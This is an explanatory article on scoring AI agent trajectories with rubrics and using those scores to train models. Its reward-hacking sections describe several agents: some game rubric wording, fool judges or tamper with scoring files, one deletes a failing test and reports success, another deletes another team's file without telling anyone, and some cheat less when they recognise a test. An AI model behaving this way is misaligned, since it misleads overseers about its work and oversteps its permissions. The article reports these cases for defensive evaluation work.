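# Grading Long AI Agent Trajectories with Rubrics

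## What a rubric grades and how it produces a score

Rubric-based grading scores a piece of work against a rubric, a written list of criteria that are each worth a set number of points. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and AI developers now use the method on AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own. It opens files, runs code or searches the web, reads the results and chooses its next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The task often ends in a report, a plan or a changed piece of software that no single test can mark right or wrong, so the developer writes a rubric and has software check the agent's work against it.

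Developers use the resulting scores to rank models and, increasingly, to train them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement. It reports that rubrics served mainly to evaluate language models until about 2023, and that developers have since also used them as training signals.

### From a folder of files to a score

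Suppose a bank analyst gives an agent a folder of forty files about a small manufacturer, including audited accounts, an earlier draft of them, bank statements, a loan agreement and some emails. The analyst wants a two-page memo on whether the company can repay a loan due in March. The agent lists the files, reads the accounts, fails to open a damaged spreadsheet, writes a short script to add up the bank statements, goes back to the loan agreement, drafts the memo and sends a closing message.

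The trajectory is the full record of that run. It contains the agent's actions, the output of its tools, its messages, its written reasoning if the developer keeps it, and the finished memo. A rollout is one attempt at the task. If the developer runs the task sixteen times, each of the sixteen rollouts produces its own trajectory, and the trajectories differ because a language model's output is partly random.

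A small rubric for the memo might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The memo gives the year-end cash balance from the audited accounts | +5 |
| The memo reports that the company broke a condition of the loan in the third quarter | +3 |
| The memo opens with a recommendation | +2 |
| The memo contains a figure that no file in the folder supports | −4 |

Each criterion here has a yes-or-no answer. Chen and colleagues call such criteria "atomic", in contrast to scales on which the grader decides how good something is. A few lines of code can check for the audited cash balance. The broken loan condition is harder to check for because the agent may describe it in any words, so the developer gives that criterion to a judge, a language model that reads the criterion and the work and decides whether the work meets it. The grader is the whole scoring system, including the code checks,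 the judge and the rule that combines their results. A false pass occurs when the grader gives credit that an expert would refuse, and a false fail occurs when it refuses credit that an expert would give.

All four criteria above concern the memo. A rubric can also cover how the agent worked, such as whether it told the analyst about the damaged spreadsheet. An outcome score records whether the user achieved their goal, and a process score records how well the agent worked given what it could control. Either score can be high when the other is low. An agent may work well and still fail because the one file it needed would not open. Or it may copy the cash balance from the draft accounts, where the figure happened to be correct. Chen and colleagues cite correct answers reached through faulty reasoning as the reason to grade the process.

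### The scoring formula

A positive weight belongs to something the memo should contain, a negative weight to a fault. The agent earns a positive weight by satisfying the criterion and earns the size of a negative weight by avoiding the fault:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{satisfied positive weights} + \text{avoided negative weights}}{\text{sum of absolute weights}}$$

For the memo the denominator is 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. Four rollouts might come out as follows.

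| Rollout | Cash balance (+5) | Broken condition (+3) | Recommendation first (+2) | Unsupported figure (−4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | 11/14 = 0.79 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| D | no | no | yes | yes | 2/14 = 0.14 |

Dividing by the total keeps every score between 0 and 1, so a developer can compare tasks whose rubrics differ in length. The weights are a judgment about what matters. Whoever wrote this rubric considered an invented figure somewhat worse than a missed loan breach, and many bankers would consider it far worse. A weighted average can also produce odd results. For example, a blank page contains no invented figure, so it scores 4/14, or 0.29, which is higher than rollout D's score.

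Some developers avoid negative weights by rewording the fault. The −4 criterion becomes "every figure in the memo has support in the folder", with a weight of +4, and the arithmetic stays the same. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an influential early account of training on rubrics, used this approach. It sorted criteria into essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and "pitfall" (0.9), and phrased each pitfall so that avoiding it earned the points.

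### Why exact-answer checks do not reach this work

Much of the recent progress in training language models came from tasks with answers that a program can verify. A math problem has a final number, and a programming problem has tests that the code passes or fails. A program can also check the memo's cash balance, but the rest of the memo has no answer key. Two good memos might have almost no sentences in common, and a memo with the correct balance might still make the broken loan condition easy to miss or recommend something foolish.

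Before rubrics, the usual substitute was a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Gunjal and colleagues object that reward models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons. The model's single score also gives the developer little idea of what was wrong with the work.

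*Rubrics as Rewards* treats the exact-answer check as a special case of the formula above. If a rubric's only criterion is "the answer matches the known correct answer", with a weight of 1, the score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which is the ordinary exact-answer reward. A longer rubric adds criteria and uses a language model judge for those that code cannot check. The same formula applies, but the score is less reliable because persuasive text around the answer may sway a language model, while it has no effect on a string comparison.

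Gunjal and colleagues tested the idea on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Language models wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on scores that GPT-4o-mini gave using these rubrics. In the best variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the formula. The resulting model beat one trained on a judge's 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using one fixed rubric for all prompts produced worse results because generic criteria missed what each prompt required.

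The HealthBench gain may overstate the improvement, since GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the final test, and a model can learn a particular judge's preferences. The multiple-choice result does not have this problem, but it is much smaller. The judge also graded only single written answers, and it could miss much more in an agent's trajectory, which is far longer.

### How scores train a model

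Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its attempts at a task. In the version most relevant here, the model attempts the same task several times and the grader scores each attempt, or rollout. The training algorithm then compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the model so that the words and actions in above-average rollouts become more likely and those in below-average ones less likely. Gunjal and colleagues used sixteen attempts per prompt and an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The four memos in the table average 0.66, so rollouts A, B and C are above average by 0.34, 0.13 and 0.05, and D is below by 0.52. GRPO also divides these differences by the spread of the group's scores, which doesn't change their order or sign. Training therefore makes rollout C slightly more likely, including its invented figure, because D's low score pulled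 the average below C's. If all four memos had scored the same, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

In the basic form of the method, one score applies to the whole trajectory. Training therefore reinforces the wasted steps in a good rollout along with the useful ones, and can separate them only through repetition over many tasks. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual objective as the expected rubric reward minus this penalty.

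### Reward hacking and its three targets

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the rubric, the grader or the environment without doing the intended work better. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it more briefly as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. An honest memo with a wrong figure is a mistake, not a hack, even if a careless judge passes it. A hack doesn't have to be planned, because training can reinforce a shortcut that the model first found by accident.

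An agent exploits a rubric when it satisfies the wording of a criterion but not its purpose. To satisfy the criterion about the broken loan condition, it might list every condition in the agreement as possibly broken, so that the list includes the right one. To satisfy the criterion about the recommendation, it might open with "management should continue to monitor the position". The judge could correctly mark both criteria as met as written, even though the memo would be useless. Hardcoding is a similar exploit in programming, where the agent writes a program that returns the expected outputs for the known test cases and solves nothing else.

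Exploiting the judge means getting a wrong verdict on a criterion that may itself be well written. For example, the agent might end by claiming that it traced every figure to a file when it traced only some. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the tests as converted. The agent was reporting to a user, not a grader, but a judge that read the closing message and skipped the file changes would have passed the work.

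The environment is everything the agent can reach while it works, including files, tools and sometimes the scoring programs. An agent preparing the memo might find a model answer left in a neighbouring folder, or change the file that a code check compares the cash balance against. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents programming problems in which an agent can hardcode the test cases or attack the environment by editing the test files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents similar opportunities, including nearby data that reveals the answer and scoring functions they can tamper with. Earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models exploiting bugs in the evaluator's scoring code, and the same models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

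The target matters because each one needs a different fix. A gap in the rubric needs better wording, a judge needs better evidence or instructions, and an exposed scoring file needs restricted access.

### How often agents do it

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such behaviour. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The rates at the top of the range were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

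These rates cover more kinds of behavior than fooling a scorer. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The estimates are also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Other tests give very different rates for the same models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% on the Gray Swan test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% on another benchmark, which is still in development. In one of its environments, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of rollouts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This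 result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a low rate on a recognisable test partly reflects how well the model recognises tests.

Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on six frontier models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy, 33% of the agents cheated. So there is no single rate of reward hacking for AI agents, or even for one model. To find out how exposed a particular grader is, a developer has to look at trajectories from the tasks it grades.

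### Grading to evaluate and grading to train

When a developer grades to evaluate a model, the score measures the model without changing it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that agent benchmarks guide the choice of models, investment and deployment. When a developer grades to train, the score changes the model, which then produces new rollouts for the same grader to score. A false pass that would be an isolated error in an evaluation therefore reinforces the behavior that earned it, and the model repeats that behavior more often.

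The US standards agency NIST describes reward hacking first as a training problem, in which a model converges on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. Evaluators also have to deal with it. Wang and colleagues point out that frontier models exploit benchmarks spontaneously, without having overfitted to them.

Evaluation and training also tolerate different errors. Suppose a judge scores all four memos in the example 0.1 too low. The average falls from 0.66 to 0.56, so the evaluation is wrong, and the model may drop below a rival that another judge graded. Group-relative training is unaffected because each memo's distance from the average stays the same. Now suppose the judge gets the overall level right but swaps the scores of B and C. The average is still 0.66, so the benchmark result doesn't change, but training now reinforces the memo with the invented figure more strongly than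 the honest memo that missed the loan breach.

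## Writing a single criterion that is hard to game

A criterion is hard to game when the easiest way to satisfy it is to do the work, and that depends mostly on its wording. It should cover only one requirement, because a judge given several at once has to decide how to score partly correct work and sometimes gives full credit. It should name the evidence that shows whether it was met, such as a figure, a file or a line of tool output. It should follow from the task the agent received, or the judge will mark down good work for leaving out something the user never wanted. An agent should not be able to meet it just by mentioning a topic or claiming success.

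### Three criteria from the loan memo

The rubric for the bank analyst's memo looks sensible, but three of its four criteria leave a gap.

| Criterion as first written | Rewritten criterion | Shortcut the rewrite closes |
|---|---|---|
| The memo reports that the company broke a condition of the loan in the third quarter | The memo names the minimum-cash condition as the only loan condition the company broke in the third quarter | Listing every condition as possibly broken |
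| The memo opens with a recommendation | The first paragraph says whether the company can repay the loan in full in March | Opening with advice to keep monitoring the position |
| The memo contains a figure that no file in the folder supports | Every figure in the memo appears in the file and on the page that the memo cites for it | Claiming in the closing message to have traced every figure |

The new version of the loan criterion contains the answer, so the judge compares the memo with a stated fact and doesn't have to work through the loan agreement. The word "only" prevents the shortcut. The drawback is that somebody has to do the analysis before writing the rubric, and if that person gets it wrong, the grader will fail every correct memo.

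The criterion about the first paragraph needs a rule for conditional answers such as "yes, if the largest customer pays on time", which a banker could reasonably give. The rule could allow them only if the memo names the event on which repayment depends, so that vague answers such as "yes, subject to market conditions" would fail.

The rewritten criterion about unsupported figures lets the judge check one page per figure instead of searching forty files to prove that a number is in none of them. But the analyst never asked for page references, so the developer has to add that request to the task. The criterion should also accept the output of the agent's own script as a source for totals the script computed, since those appear on no page. Small repairs like these are typical, because a first rewrite usually fixes one problem and introduces a smaller one.

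### Faults in rubrics that a model writes

Writing criteria this way takes expert time on every task, so many developers have a language model do it. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, for example, generates a new rubric for each task. It grades computer-use agents, which operate websites by clicking and typing. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe how the verifier's early rubrics went wrong and what they changed in response.

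The rubric-writing model often added criteria that the task didn't require. One task was to find a live music event on the ticket site Eventbrite and then find songs by the artists on Spotify. Besides these two requirements, the rubric had criteria for ticket information, event links and Spotify links, none of which the user had requested. If each of the five criteria were worth one point, an agent that did exactly what the user wanted would score 2 out of 5. Training on this rubric would also teach an agent to pad its answers with links. Rosset and colleagues call the unrequested criteria phantom criteria, and they now instruct the model to include only what the task requires.

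Another fault was that agents were penalised several times for one mistake. Suppose one criterion is "identify the correct neighbourhood" and the next is "search for hotels in that neighbourhood". An agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood loses points on both, even if it searched competently. The remedy is to grade each criterion on whether the agent acted reasonably given the information it had at that step. In one run, the agent had to work out which singer across two boy bands has the longest last name, then find his net worth. It chose Timberlake, though Kirkpatrick is a letter longer. The verifier deducted points for that choice but not for the later step of finding and reporting Timberlake's net worth.

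The user still got the wrong answer. This way of grading is safe only because the Universal Verifier also gives a separate outcome score. Without that score, an agent could swap a hard task for an easier one at the first step and get nearly full marks on the rest.

Early versions also wrote the rubric and scored the trajectory in a single call to the model. Because the model had seen the agent's work, it wrote lenient criteria that the work would satisfy, or criteria that described what the agent had done rather than what the user had asked for. Rosset and colleagues now use one call to write the rubric from the task alone and later calls to score the trajectory. A rubric written this way can't cover everything an agent might do. When a user asked to compare shipping options for a car part, the agent put the part in the shopping cart, and no criterion covered that. The verifier therefore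 makes an extra pass over the trajectory to look for unrequested side effects and can add a criterion for them.

The last of these problems comes from tasks with a fallback, such as "buy organic blueberries, or if unavailable, buy non-organic". A rubric that gives a point for each kind of blueberry caps a perfect agent at half marks, since it should buy only one. The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional and leaves out those whose condition did not arise:

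$$\text{process score} = \frac{\text{points earned on applicable criteria}}{\text{maximum points on applicable criteria}}$$

For the loan memo, the criterion "the agent tells the analyst which file would not open" would apply only in runs where a file failed to open. A conditional criterion gives the agent a new way to game the grading, because it can say that the organic berries were out of stock without checking. The grader therefore has to use the trajectory to determine whether the condition held. The Universal Verifier uses the screenshots and gives them priority over the agent's own account.

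Rosset and colleagues measured their verifier's agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Over 32 experiments in three weeks, one expert raised kappa from near zero to about 0.7, and the finished verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Rosset and colleagues estimate that rubric design accounted for roughly half of the gain, which is striking for a part of the system that consists entirely of wording. They call the estimate anecdotal, and it rests on an expert's reading of a development log. The expert changed many parts of the system in turn, and the ablations, in which researchers alter one component to see its effect, swapped the language models but left the rubric rules in place.

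### How common the faults are

Microsoft's list comes from one system, whereas *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubric faults more broadly. Three experts made 255 annotations on 85 rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three by language models. They grouped their free-form criticisms into categories, then revised these over four rounds until they found no new kinds of fault in new rubrics, which left eight categories. In a final check, pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64.

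The table gives the share of rubrics with each fault and the best F1 score a language model achieved at detecting that fault when its prompt included the taxonomy. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector finds most of the real faults and raises few false alarms.

| Fault | What is wrong | Human-written | Model-written | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Words such as "clear" with nothing to anchor them | 52.6% | 86.7% | 0.925 |
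| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one item | 26.3% | 60.0% | 0.702 |
| Ungrounded | A factual check with no reference answer or procedure | 42.1% | 46.7% | 0.651 |
| Misaligned or rigid | The wrong goal, or needless strictness | 63.2% | 20.0% | 0.778 |
| Missing criteria | A requirement of the task that no item covers | 47.4% | 36.7% | 0.706 |
| Hackable | Full marks available for padding | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.000 |
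| Low signal | Good and bad work score alike | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.667 |
| Redundant | One requirement scored more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% | 0.643 |

Models tend to write vague, bundled criteria, while people write sharper ones that are more often too strict. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, so a single rubric changes a percentage by three to five points. The gaps for subjective, non-atomic and rigid criteria are large enough to be reliable despite this, but those for redundant and ungrounded criteria are too small.

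The detection scores look better than they are because subjective wording was so common. It appeared in 35 of the 48 rubrics used for one of the analyses, so a detector that flagged every rubric without reading it would reach an F1 of 0.843. Qi and colleagues also tried statistical signals, such as how often several models using the same rubric agree on the better of two answers. On subjective wording, that signal also scored 0.843. The language models did beat this baseline, but by less than one would think from a score of 0.925 alone.

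The zero for hackable rubrics matters most here, but it is also the least certain number in the table, because only four of the test rubrics had the fault. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro missed all four. A later experiment with an extended version of the RIFT taxonomy was more hopeful. The researchers took 60 sound rubrics and had a model rewrite half the criteria in each so that surface features, such as keywords or length, would satisfy them. A judge then rated how essential the criteria were to the task, and its ratings fell further than for any other planted fault. A randomly chosen damaged rubric rated below a randomly chosen sound one 87% of the time. The results may differ because planted faults are cruder than natural ones, or because asking "is this essential to the task?" works better than asking "could somebody game this?". The second explanation would be useful to developers, and it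 would be easy to test on naturally faulty rubrics.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to medical benchmarks, treats subjective, non-atomic and ungrounded wording as faults of a single criterion. It treats hackability, missing criteria, low signal and redundancy as faults of the rubric as a whole. One of the RIFT examples shows how a rubric can be hackable even when each criterion is well worded. The task is to give a recommendation, and the rubric awards five points for listing at least ten advantages and five for listing at least ten disadvantages. Both criteria are atomic and easy to check, but an agent can get full marks for twenty padded bullet points and no recommendation.

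### Criteria against self-praise

Some shortcuts only show up once training has begun. Researchers at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a judge to check each response against a rubric (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *AdvancedIF*). In early runs, the model started adding lines that did nothing for the user, such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge gave it undeserved credit.

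He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires it to be complete, without a cut-off last sentence. They report that these criteria stopped the self-praise and overlong responses in their experiments, and that both came back when they removed the criteria. They give examples but no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

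The scoring rule probably helped. In this training setup the model earned a reward only if it met every criterion, so one line of self-praise could lose it the whole reward. With a weighted average, failing the same criterion would lose it only a few points, which it might regain if the self-praise swayed the judge on other criteria.

"Weird artifacts" is subjective by the RIFT standard, but it works because the example after it shows the judge what to look for. A ban on self-evaluation would also be a poor fit for many agents. In the loan example, the analyst wants the agent to end by saying what it checked and which file was damaged, and the ban would penalize an honest report. A better rule for agents is to give a claim of success no credit unless the trajectory contains evidence for it.

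He and colleagues also guarded against phantom criteria in their benchmark by having the person who wrote each prompt write its rubric, so the criteria reflected what that person had meant. This was too slow for the training data, so they fine-tuned a model on thousands of expert examples to write those rubrics. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score between the model's criteria and the experts' from 0.639 to 0.790. A fair number of criteria still appeared only in the model's rubrics or only in the experts'.

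### Criteria for a particular code repository

A model that sees only the task has to guess what good work looks like. In software it can look first. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics*, a study from the data company Scale, gave a rubric-writing agent the bug report and the whole code repository. The agent searches files and reads code as a new developer would, then writes weighted criteria under four headings:

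- File change covers whether the edits are in the right place and no larger than necessary.
- Spec alignment covers the requirements in the bug report.
- Integrity covers shortcuts such as hardcoding expected values or disabling tests.
- Runtime covers whether the code will run, including missing imports and unhandled edge cases.

A separate judge then marks each proposed fix, or patch, as passing or failing each criterion. It does not run any code.

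In an example from Django, a web framework, the model had no access to the repository and wrote that the patch should "touch the right code path and fix the filtering behavior". When it had access, it named the file to change, the function whose interface had to stay the same, and the edge case to handle. A judge can check those details without understanding the bug.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with hidden tests. A coding model wrote 16 patches for each bug, and the rubric was used to pick the best. The chosen patch passed the hidden tests 54.2% of the time when Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B wrote the patches and 40.6% when the weaker Qwen3-32B did. The best alternative that didn't use an agent, a model trained to classify patches as good or bad, scored 4.0 and 3.5 points lower. When the rubric writer had no access to the repository,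 the pass rate fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder patches and 4.0 for Qwen3-32B patches. So on the stronger model's patches, the rubric kept most of its advantage over the classifier even without that access.

The rubric also scored a patch that passed the tests higher than one that failed about 89% of the time. Stronger models wrote longer rubrics, with more than 20 criteria from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 10 from Qwen3-32B. Raghavendra and colleagues think the extra criteria help because they separate patches that a short rubric would score the same.

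They then looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In 54% of these cases the rubric's objection was valid, for example because the patch hid a symptom without fixing the cause. In the other 46%, the criterion was redundant, inconsistent with the tests or too specific about how to fix the bug. Naming a file, as the Django criterion does, risks being too specific, because the criterion fails a correct patch if a developer fixes the bug somewhere else. An expert who reads "must modify this file" in a rubric should ask whether the bug report makes that necessary or the rubric writer has merely thought of one solution.

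None of this shows that the rubrics would stay reliable as a training reward. The patches came from models that had never been trained against the rubrics, and incorrect patches mostly scored well on integrity. The rubrics were therefore mostly grading failed attempts at the task, which are easier to grade than cheating.

### Does splitting a judgment into criteria help?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, mostly found that a judge does better with one broad question than with several narrow ones, contrary to what everything above assumes.

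They compared five ways of using a language model as a grader. The simplest, "single rubric", puts the instructions, the task, the scoring scale and the work into one prompt and asks for a score. Two others split the judgment into parts. In "criteria decomposition", a model turns a general scale into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights. In "list of items", the judge answers yes or no to each item in a separate call, and the grader adds up the answers. The remaining two rewrite the prompt automatically.

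The team ran these on four sets of work that experts had already scored:

- PERSUADE contains essays by school students, of which the team used 235.
- HarmBench contains 596 responses to harmful requests, scored by how far the model complied.
- BioTAQ contains 48 long answers to biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items.
- TwistDNA contains agent trajectories, in which a model tries to order DNA through a supplier's software interface.

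The five judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table shows the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score as a fraction of the scale, so 0.10 means the judge was off by a tenth of the scale on average. The averages are simple means over the five judges.

| Work graded | How the judgment was split | GPT-4.1, single | GPT-4.1, split | Five-judge average, single | Five-judge average, split |
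|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Criteria decomposition | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.156 |
| Harmful requests | Criteria decomposition | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.119 | 0.257 |
| Biology answers | List of items | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.168 | 0.146 |
| Agent trajectories | List of items | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.058 | 0.092 |

Decomposition did worse with every judge on both sets where the team tried it, and it roughly doubled the error on harmful requests. The list of items did better on the biology answers, but almost all of its advantage came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Without that judge, both average errors are 0.14. On agent trajectories, the list of items did worse with all five judges.

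Dev and colleagues' headline finding is that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker baseline graders, GPT-4.1 nano and an older open model called Prometheus. They also used those baselines in their significance tests, so they did not directly test the differences in the table. For GPT-4.1 on agent trajectories, the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

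The study has other limits. All five judges are now old, and four came from OpenAI. None is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. The team left reasoning models out because of cost, delay and the difficulty of repeating results exactly. The rubrics for TwistDNA and BioTAQ are secret because of their biological content, so outsiders can't check whether the yes-or-no items were good.

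The published decomposed criteria for essays differ greatly from the kind this section recommends. There are four subcriteria, each scored from 1 to 6 using descriptions such as "competent critical thinking". A judge that has trouble with one subjective scale therefore has to apply four, and the result also depends on a set of weights. The algorithm chose those weights using 85 synthetic essays, and it gave 49% of the total to structure and coherence, more than to argument and evidence combined. A person reviewed the result and changed nothing. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, decompositions of the same size as the one in the final test had an error of 0.08 to 0.09 on synthetic essays, while the error on real essays was 0.142. The gap looks like overfitting, as Dev and colleagues suspect.

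The single rubric still contains criteria. For the biology answers, it contained the same expert list that the list-of-items method used, and the two methods differed in whether the judge read the items together or one at a time. The result is therefore consistent with other work. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the best variant also let the judge read the whole rubric and give one rating. The Universal Verifier gathers evidence separately for each criterion, but then rescores the complete rubric in a single call.

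The studies also measured different things. Dev and colleagues measured how close a grader's score came to the experts' score, while Raghavendra and colleagues measured whether the rubric picked the best of 16 patches. A uniform error, like the one in the loan memo example, hurts a grader only on the first measure.

On the agent trajectories, yes-or-no items did worse with every judge, and no difference in wording or measurement clearly explains the result. Perhaps the steps of an order depend on one another, and a judge that grades one item at a time fails to account for the rest. A fairly small experiment could test this using trajectories with expert verdicts and two rubrics for each task, a general scale and a list of yes-or-no criteria that name their evidence. A current judge would apply each rubric twice, once in a single call and once in pieces, and the researchers would compare its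 errors, its rankings and the number of false passes it gave to work designed to cheat. If the list did better only when the judge applied it in a single call, separate calls would explain the RAND result. If the general scale still did better, much of the advice about writing narrow criteria would need another justification, such as making errors easier to find. For now, the evidence favors writing the criteria separately and giving them to the judge together.

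## Combining criteria: penalties, gates and partial credit

A rubric whose criteria are all sound can still produce a poor reward if the scoring rule combines them badly. In a weighted average, passing one criterion can make up for failing any other, and an agent earns points for avoiding faults even if it did no work. Developers often respond by adding a gate, a criterion that fails the whole trajectory if it isn't met. Gates can fix both problems, but a mistaken gate does far more damage than a mistaken criterion in an average, and a gate that few rollouts pass gives a model little to learn from.

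### Points for an empty page

In the loan example, a blank page scores 0.29 just by avoiding the −4 penalty. Rewording the fault as a requirement doesn't fix this, because a memo without figures still satisfies "every figure in the memo has support".

This is mostly an oddity in an evaluation, but it can do harm in training. Suppose the task is hard and most early attempts resemble rollout D, which scored 0.14. An agent that gives up and saves an empty file would score twice as much, so training would make giving up more likely.

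Some developers subtract penalties instead of paying for their absence. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give this version of the formula, in which $w_i$ is a criterion's weight and $p_i$ is the judge's verdict, from 0 to 1, on whether the criterion describes the work:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\text{sum of positive weights}}$$

The blank page now scores 0, and rollouts A to D score 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 and −0.2. The blank page still scores higher than D, although the new scores look more sensible. For this rubric, the new score is the old one multiplied by 1.4, minus 0.4. GRPO's comparison within the group cancels both the multiplication and the subtraction, so the model learns the same thing it would have learned from the old score.

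A gate does change the order. If the memo must contain a recommendation on the loan to score anything, the blank page drops to zero and D keeps its 0.14.

### A wrong headline figure for five percent

Suppose the developer expands the rubric to twenty equally weighted criteria, one of which checks the year-end cash balance. A memo that gets only the balance wrong scores 0.95. If another memo has the correct balance but misses two small points, perhaps a date format and a section heading, it scores 0.90, so training on this rubric favors the memo with the wrong balance.

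A larger weight can solve this problem for one criterion but not for two. If the balance has a weight of $w$ and each of the other nineteen criteria has a weight of 1, a memo that gets only the balance wrong scores $19/(19+w)$. A memo with the right balance that misses $m$ small points scores $(19+w-m)/(19+w)$, which is higher only if $w$ is greater than $m$. For the second memo to score higher however many small points it misses, $w$ has to exceed 19, which means the balance has more than half the total weight. Two criteria can't both have more than half.

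Gates avoid the problem by multiplying instead of adding:

$$\text{score} = g_1 \times g_2 \times \cdots \times g_k \times \text{weighted average}$$

Each $g$ is 1 if the trajectory passes that gate and 0 if it fails. In the original four-memo example, a gate against unsupported figures lowers the scores of C and D to 0 and leaves A at 1.00 and B at 0.79. C is then below the group's average of 0.45, so training no longer reinforces its invented figure.

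### Blockers in FrontierCode

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around this rule. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 programming tasks written by maintainers of well-known open-source projects. Each task tests whether the maintainer would merge the agent's patch, meaning accept it into the project.

Maintainers label every criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A criterion is a blocker if failing it would stop a merge, for example because the patch behaves incorrectly, damages existing features or, on some tasks, changes files it wasn't permitted to. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets the weighted total of the criteria it met, including non-blockers. The benchmark also reports a pass rate, which is the share of patches that pass every blocker.

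Code verifies many of the criteria, and a language model judges the more subjective qualities. One code check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code. The tests should fail there, because a test that passes does not detect the bug. Another check limits which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change.

One published task shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent has to write a function that prints warnings to the error output, then use it for every warning in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The program behaves the same either way, but if somebody later changes where the function sends its output, the warning's lines will end up in different places, and the maintainer made this a blocker. A weighted average would have taken off a few points,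 whereas the gate gives the patch the same score as one that doesn't compile.

That is defensible for a benchmark of mergeable code, since a patch the maintainer sends back is not yet mergeable. But a low score is not evidence of broken code. When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on the full set. Scores have risen since, though on a revised benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0.

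A gate can also apply to how the agent worked. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that this version gave zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, such as consulting a source that contained the solution, even if the patch itself was excellent.

### What a wrong gate costs

Suppose a judge wrongly fails a correct cash balance 5% of the time. If the balance is one of twenty equal criteria, this error lowers a flawless memo's score by 0.0025 points on average. If the balance is a gate, the average loss is 0.05 points, twenty times as much. With five gates, each with an independent 5% chance of a false fail, about 23% of flawless memos score zero.

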